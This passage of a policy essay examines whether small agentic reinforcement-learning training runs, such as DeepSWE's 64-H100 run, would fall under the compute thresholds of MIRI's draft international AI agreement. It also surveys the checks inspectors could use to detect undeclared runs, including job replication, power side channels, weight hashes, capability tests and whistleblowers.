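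The method also depends on a complete list of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first to fail as violations need less compute. Epoch AI's public research had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

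Those figures come from public sources, and Epoch looked only for large facilities, so governments with legal powers and intelligence agencies could do much better. Still, satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and DeepSWE needed 64 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already know about. In the system they describe, inspectors monitor each chip, so a smaller violation doesn't by itself make the monitoring less effective, though more actors could commit one and enforcement would cost more. This doesn't help an audit of totals, because their system relies on watching what individual chips do and, in the worst case, on switching the facility off.

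### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

Among the proposals with detailed limits, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI comes closest to the scale of small agentic runs. Under the agreement, any further training of a model that already exists when it takes effect counts as post-training.

| Limit | What it covers | What the draft requires | DeepSWE's run in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
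| 10²² FLOP | any training run | report, written approval and monitoring | just below, by hardware count |
| 10²³ FLOP | post-training | ban | about a tenth |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | any training run | ban | about a hundredth |
| 16 H100-equivalents | a cluster of chips | a declared, monitored facility | 64 H100s, four times the limit |

DeepSWE is "just below" the first limit only because the hardware-based count assumes 30% utilization, which gives 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 31%, the count would be above the limit of 10²², and at the Commission's 50% it would be 1.6 × 10²². The token-based count is less than a tenth of the limit. The draft defines FLOP by the number of operations actually done, which favours the lower figures. Even so, two competent people could disagree about whether the developers of this run would have needed permission, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our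 example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities.

Scher and colleagues chose these thresholds mostly with superintelligence in mind. They set the 10²⁴ ban slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models in August 2025, to leave a buffer for better algorithms. They add the 10²³ limit because developers had already released many strong models. They argue that nobody can stop people from using those models, but governments could still prevent large modifications to them. The monitoring threshold of 10²² is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

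Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. By their calculation, 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the 16-bit precision and 30% utilization assumed here for DeepSWE, reaching 10²² would take about 24 days. They acknowledge that people could reach the lowest threshold on unmonitored chips, but consider training on that scale an acceptable risk when combined with restrictions on AI research.

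Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, so MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble and prefers to set them low. It also says that the effect of post-training compute on performance is much less well understood than that of pre-training compute. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy as well, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concludes that a limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

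A fixed compute threshold protects less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI says more recent data suggests a faster decline. The estimate doesn't cover agentic runs, and nobody has measured a comparable rate for them. If the threefold rate applied to them, a result that took 9,216 GPU-hours in 2025 would take about 1,000 in 2027. The draft allows its technical body to change the thresholds, including through emergency changes that last up to 30 days, and it restricts research partly to slow the fall in compute needed.

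### Small agentic runs under the draft

Every coding and AppWorld run with a hardware count in the earlier tables falls below 10²² FLOP, so under the draft, developers could carry out all of them without asking anyone. Runs on more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to take place in a monitored facility, where inspectors verify how the chips are used, but the training would still be lawful. A tool-only rule without a size limit would forbid any of these runs that was part of training a general autonomous agent.

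The argument that models trained with 10²² FLOP seem harmless doesn't apply well to these runs. A model trained from scratch with that much compute is weak, but Qwen3-32B has already been trained with hundreds of times as much, on the assumptions used above, and a little more training can change what it does. The draft lets people keep using existing models, including ones trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the strength of an agent trained below the threshold depends mainly on the strongest model available to start from.

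A stronger base model would not necessarily push the run over the limit either. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, slightly more than Qwen3-32B, so a run with as many tokens as DeepSWE's would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated by token count. At 30,000 tokens per episode, a developer could train DeepSeek-V3 on more than a million episodes, compared with about 100,000 in DeepSWE's run, before reaching 10²² FLOP.

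Inspectors look at the kind of training in runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, but their list of approved techniques is meant to keep out new algorithms, not agents. MIRI says monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, and GRPO was published in 2024, so an agentic run that uses it could qualify. The American or Chinese inspectors could still refuse the run, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

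The research restrictions leave a similar gap. As MIRI summarizes them, they cover methods that would significantly advance general AI systems towards superintelligence or sharply reduce the compute needed to train them. Repeating a published recipe on an existing model would probably do neither. This gap is consistent with the draft's purpose of preventing superintelligence, since an agent that fixes 42% of a set of software bugs is far from superintelligent. The gap would be serious only in an agreement meant to keep AI systems from becoming agents.

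The limits would restrict the largest reinforcement-learning runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run exceeds the threshold for the post-training ban if its compute is counted from hardware (1.1 × 10²³ FLOP), but not if it is counted from tokens (at most 8 × 10²² FLOP). Llama-Nemotron Ultra's run would also be banned by the hardware count. The limits take effect at around 100,000 GPU-hours, about ten times the size of DeepSWE's run and far above the estimated minimums for training a single skill.

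Lowering the monitoring threshold enough to cover the small runs could make university labs subject to it. The smaller AppWorld run took about 10²⁰ FLOP by token count, a hundredth of the current threshold. At the draft's assumed speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²⁰ FLOP in less than two hours. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab has, so such a lab could need American and Chinese inspectors to approve an afternoon of fine-tuning, even if the model would never use a tool.

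## What an inspector can check when totals cannot decide

An agentic training run that is too small to show up in compute totals leaves other traces. It occupies particular chips, changes the model's weights and sends commands to hundreds of containers, and usually several people know about it. An inspector can look for each of these, but most of the checks need far more access than an audit of totals does.

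In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. They think states could eventually answer these with six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But they designed the layers for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would supply 1.44 million GPU-hours, over 150 times what DeepSWE's run used.

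### Declaring and repeating individual jobs

Instead of reporting a yearly total, a developer could declare each job separately, listing its starting weights, code, data, chip time and final weights. Training programs regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An inspector can start from one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The inspector can also read the code to see whether the job used an environment and a reward.

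Repeating a developer's jobs to check them requires access to its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and call that "a tall order".

Measured results so far come from small networks. *SciCheck* (2026) spot-checked training runs of three types of network and rejected every run with deliberately wrong labels. It accepted 31–47% of the most mildly fabricated runs, but none of the most heavily fabricated ones. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one network type. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 honest runs would have to explain about 440 rejections.

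An agentic run is harder to repeat because the model chooses its tokens partly at random and its tools may respond differently the second time. But if the developer saves the episodes and rewards, the inspector can repeat just the weight updates. For DeepSWE, that would take about three GPU-hours per step, based on the earlier estimate of 570 GPU-hours for all 200 steps.

Choosing jobs at random is a poor way to catch small runs. If an inspector repeats 100 of 10,000 jobs, a single misdescribed job has a 1% chance of being among them. An inspector would do better to start with jobs that produced a deployed model or used many containers.

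The records must also be trustworthy. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that signs a record of each job's model, data and settings so that a verifier can later detect changes. The platform handles only tabular and image tasks, and its signatures provide no evidence about jobs that ran elsewhere.

### Checking that the chips did nothing else

Repeating a declared job can't show whether the same chips also did other work. Several groups have tested whether physical signals can. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables and trained a classifier on five-second recordings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that GPUs report about themselves. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*,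 Kimpson (2026) recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility's power meter and searched for the rhythm of large training runs, whose chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results.

| Study | Signal | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
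| Gargiulo and Kulp | current into one GPU | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | one H200, 17 language models |
| Rahman and Tajdari | the GPU's own readings | 98% accuracy in identifying training | nine types of GPU |
| Kimpson | current into one GPU | found all 188 hidden training episodes, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | one H200, one 168-million-parameter model |
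| Kimpson and colleagues | power of a whole facility | found at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate | simulation of an operator who hides nothing |

Detection was worse in some tests where the operator disguised the training. Detection from the GPU's own readings fell to 43% in the hardest case.

Three of these methods look for training, which a tool-only rule mostly allows, so a developer who fine-tunes a translation model would trigger them. Neither study with a current probe included reinforcement learning, so we don't know how a run that alternates between generating text and updating weights would register. The facility simulation is also poorly suited to finding small runs, because it looks for one dominant training run and its innocent facility already has four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs.

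Kimpson's method checks whether the work matches the declaration, which is more useful than checking totals. But an alarm means only that the work is undeclared, and incomplete reference recordings can cause one. When the recordings left out prompt processing, a normal part of serving a model, the method flagged all prompt processing. In a separate check using recordings from a single session, it flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day. That rate is uncertain because the test chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

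Inspectors could also use power draw to estimate the most computation a machine could be hiding. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Repeating the declared work lowers this limit to 34%, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower it to 5.9%. Both lower figures depend on observing the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet do reliably from outside. If 5.9% held for the 64 H100s that trained DeepSWE, they could hide about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP over six days, roughly as much as the training run itself used.

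### Comparing declared and deployed weights

An inspector can use hashes to check whether two sets of weights are identical without seeing either. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the string. If the deployed model's hash matches the one recorded at the end of a declared job, that job produced the model. The hash of each job's starting weights should also match that of an earlier job's result or a published model. If any of these hashes has no match, a job is missing from the record.

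This check detects any change, including many legitimate ones. Developers convert weights to a less precise format to save memory, merge low-rank updates into the main weights, and make late safety fixes. The inspector can repeat a declared conversion and compare the result. The size of a change doesn't reliably show how much it matters, since rank-1 updates worked as well as full training in the mathematics experiments described earlier.

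It is harder to confirm that the hash comes from the model users are querying. Scher and Thiergart propose running the model in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot dealt with keeping the tests and the model secret, not with finding undeclared training.

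### Testing the model before and after a declared run

If a run taught a model to summarize documents, as its developer declares, the model shouldn't get much better at repairing software. An inspector can test this by giving the model the same multi-step tasks before and after the run, with the same scaffold and limits. The inspector needs access to both versions but not to the weights or the training data. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body request checkpoints from monitored runs, but most small agentic runs fall below its monitoring threshold.

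The number of attempts needed depends on the size of the gain. With the same two-standard-deviation trigger as for the totals, and a 98% chance of catching a true gain of size d, each version needs about

attempts = 8 ÷ d²

That comes to 200 attempts for a 20-point gain and 3,200 for a 5-point gain, or about six attempts at each of 500 tasks.

Testing a model on multi-step tasks before and after training is one of the easier checks to start using, because benchmark testing is routine. The test can show that the model improved, but not what kind of training caused the improvement. Permitted training can also improve an agent, just as training only on mathematics made Cheng and colleagues' model better at a planning puzzle.

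### Environments, rewards and ordinary processors

A run like DeepSWE's, which used hundreds of containers, can leave container logs, task files, reward code and saved episodes. It can also leave a record of new weights sent to the chips that generate episodes after each update.

Heavy container use is weak evidence of reinforcement learning, because honest developers also test agents, generate data for fine-tuning and run their own software tests. An inspector can learn more from the code that connects the environment to the weights, since reinforcement learning sends scores to a program that changes the weights, while an evaluation puts them in a report. An inspector who finds groups of eight attempts at the same task, each group from a slightly newer model, has strong evidence of an agentic reinforcement learning run.

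Many companies already keep these records, but an inspector would have to search code repositories, job schedulers and storage to read them. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because code and data take up so little physical space. None of the detection tests above used environment records, so we can't use their results to estimate how often this check would find a run or lead to a false accusation against a developer.

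### Interviews, whistleblowers and research controls

Staff can explain what a computing job was for, which sensors cannot detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the verification layers closest to ready, since they have precedents and need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 92% when 50 people know and 23% when five do.

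Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that staff-based layers would be reliable for small deployments of frontier models, because so few people need to be involved. The same is probably true of small training runs, especially when the recipe is public.

Employees may also report honest activity. An engineer who sees a model working through thousands of coding tasks may not know whether the model is being tested or trained, and colleagues may disagree about what counts as a general agent. Interviewers would need to ask about specific computing jobs and compare the answers with the logs.

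Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce limits on research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so tracking them may be feasible. These measures would help inspectors find research on new training methods, but not training runs that reuse a published method, which the limits probably don't cover.

### An unexplained 20 points

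Suppose a developer declares a tool model whose recipe should give it 25% on 500 multi-step tasks, but it scores 45%. The gap is far too large to be sampling noise, but it might be an error in the prediction. If the prediction's errors were like those of the curves for tool-using agents described earlier, a 20-point miss would be fairly ordinary for a prediction based only on the amount of data (average error 0.17) and very unusual for one that also included the data's composition (average error 0.03).

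The inspector then has to rule out several other explanations. The examples come from runs described earlier.

| Possible explanation | How large the effect can be | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A better scaffold | Dettmers raised a model from almost nothing to 24% | test an earlier declared checkpoint in the same scaffold |
| Different test settings | two groups measured 31% and 57% for Qwen3.5-9B before their runs | fix the tools, turn limit and reasoning mode |
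| More attempts | DeepSWE scored 42% with one attempt and 59% with 16 and a selector | allow one attempt and no selector |
| Fine-tuning on recorded episodes | SERA rose from 24% to 44% with 7,400 episodes | search the declared data and repeat the fine-tuning |
| A stronger starting model | before their runs, Qwen3-32B scored 24% and Qwen3.5-9B 57% | compare the hash of the starting weights |
| Remembered answers | varies | use tasks newer than the model |

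Testing an earlier checkpoint settles several of these at once. If it also scores 20 points above its predicted score under the same conditions, the later training didn't cause the gap. If only the new model beats its prediction, the inspector should repeat the declared fine-tuning from the declared starting weights. A job the size of SERA's 7,400-episode run costs about $1,400, so an inspector could afford to repeat it several times with different random seeds.

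If models retrained with the declared recipe score about 45%, the recipe explains the result. The legality of that training depends on whether the rule covers imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

If the repeated models score about 25%, something is missing from the declaration. It could be an agentic run, but the developer may instead have left out a fine-tuning job or submitted the wrong checkpoint. The inspector should look for a break in the chain of weights, environments connected to a training program, and unassigned chip time between the last declared checkpoint and the release. For a gain of this size, the unassigned time could be anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand GPU-hours.

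Illustrative figures show why the order matters. Suppose one tool model in 100 has had an undeclared agentic run, and 80% of those models show a surprise this large, compared with 5% of honest ones. A model with such a surprise then has only a 14% chance of having had the run. If ruling out innocent explanations cuts the share of honest models that still show such a surprise from 5% to 0.5%, the chance rises to 62%. A 62% chance justifies a closer investigation but is too low for a heavy penalty. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty.

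### Can several weak checks replace a precise total?

On the optimistic view, each check has to find only some violations, because the others may catch what it misses. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of revealing a run, at least one will reveal it 78% of the time. False alarms also add up, so if each check wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, the three together flag 14%. An inspector can lower that rate by requiring a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They say the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development.

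The checks are less independent than this calculation assumes, because repeated jobs, weight comparisons and environment records all rely on the developer's own files. One incomplete archive weakens all three. The checks also help only where inspectors know about the chips, and a run like DeepSWE's needs just 64. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from noise, and that checking small-scale computing could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware.

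The sceptics have the stronger case about a rule that covers every small run. At a large developer that keeps good records and has inspectors on site, layered checks could plausibly expose an agentic run that the totals miss. But the inspectors would need the intrusive access to code, data, model versions and staff that the sceptics say such a rule requires. Network taps and security features in chips might eventually make inspections less intrusive by checking code and data without revealing them to a person. Baker and colleagues think both might even work for small deployments of frontier models, but both have unsolved security problems, and some existing chips might need replacing.
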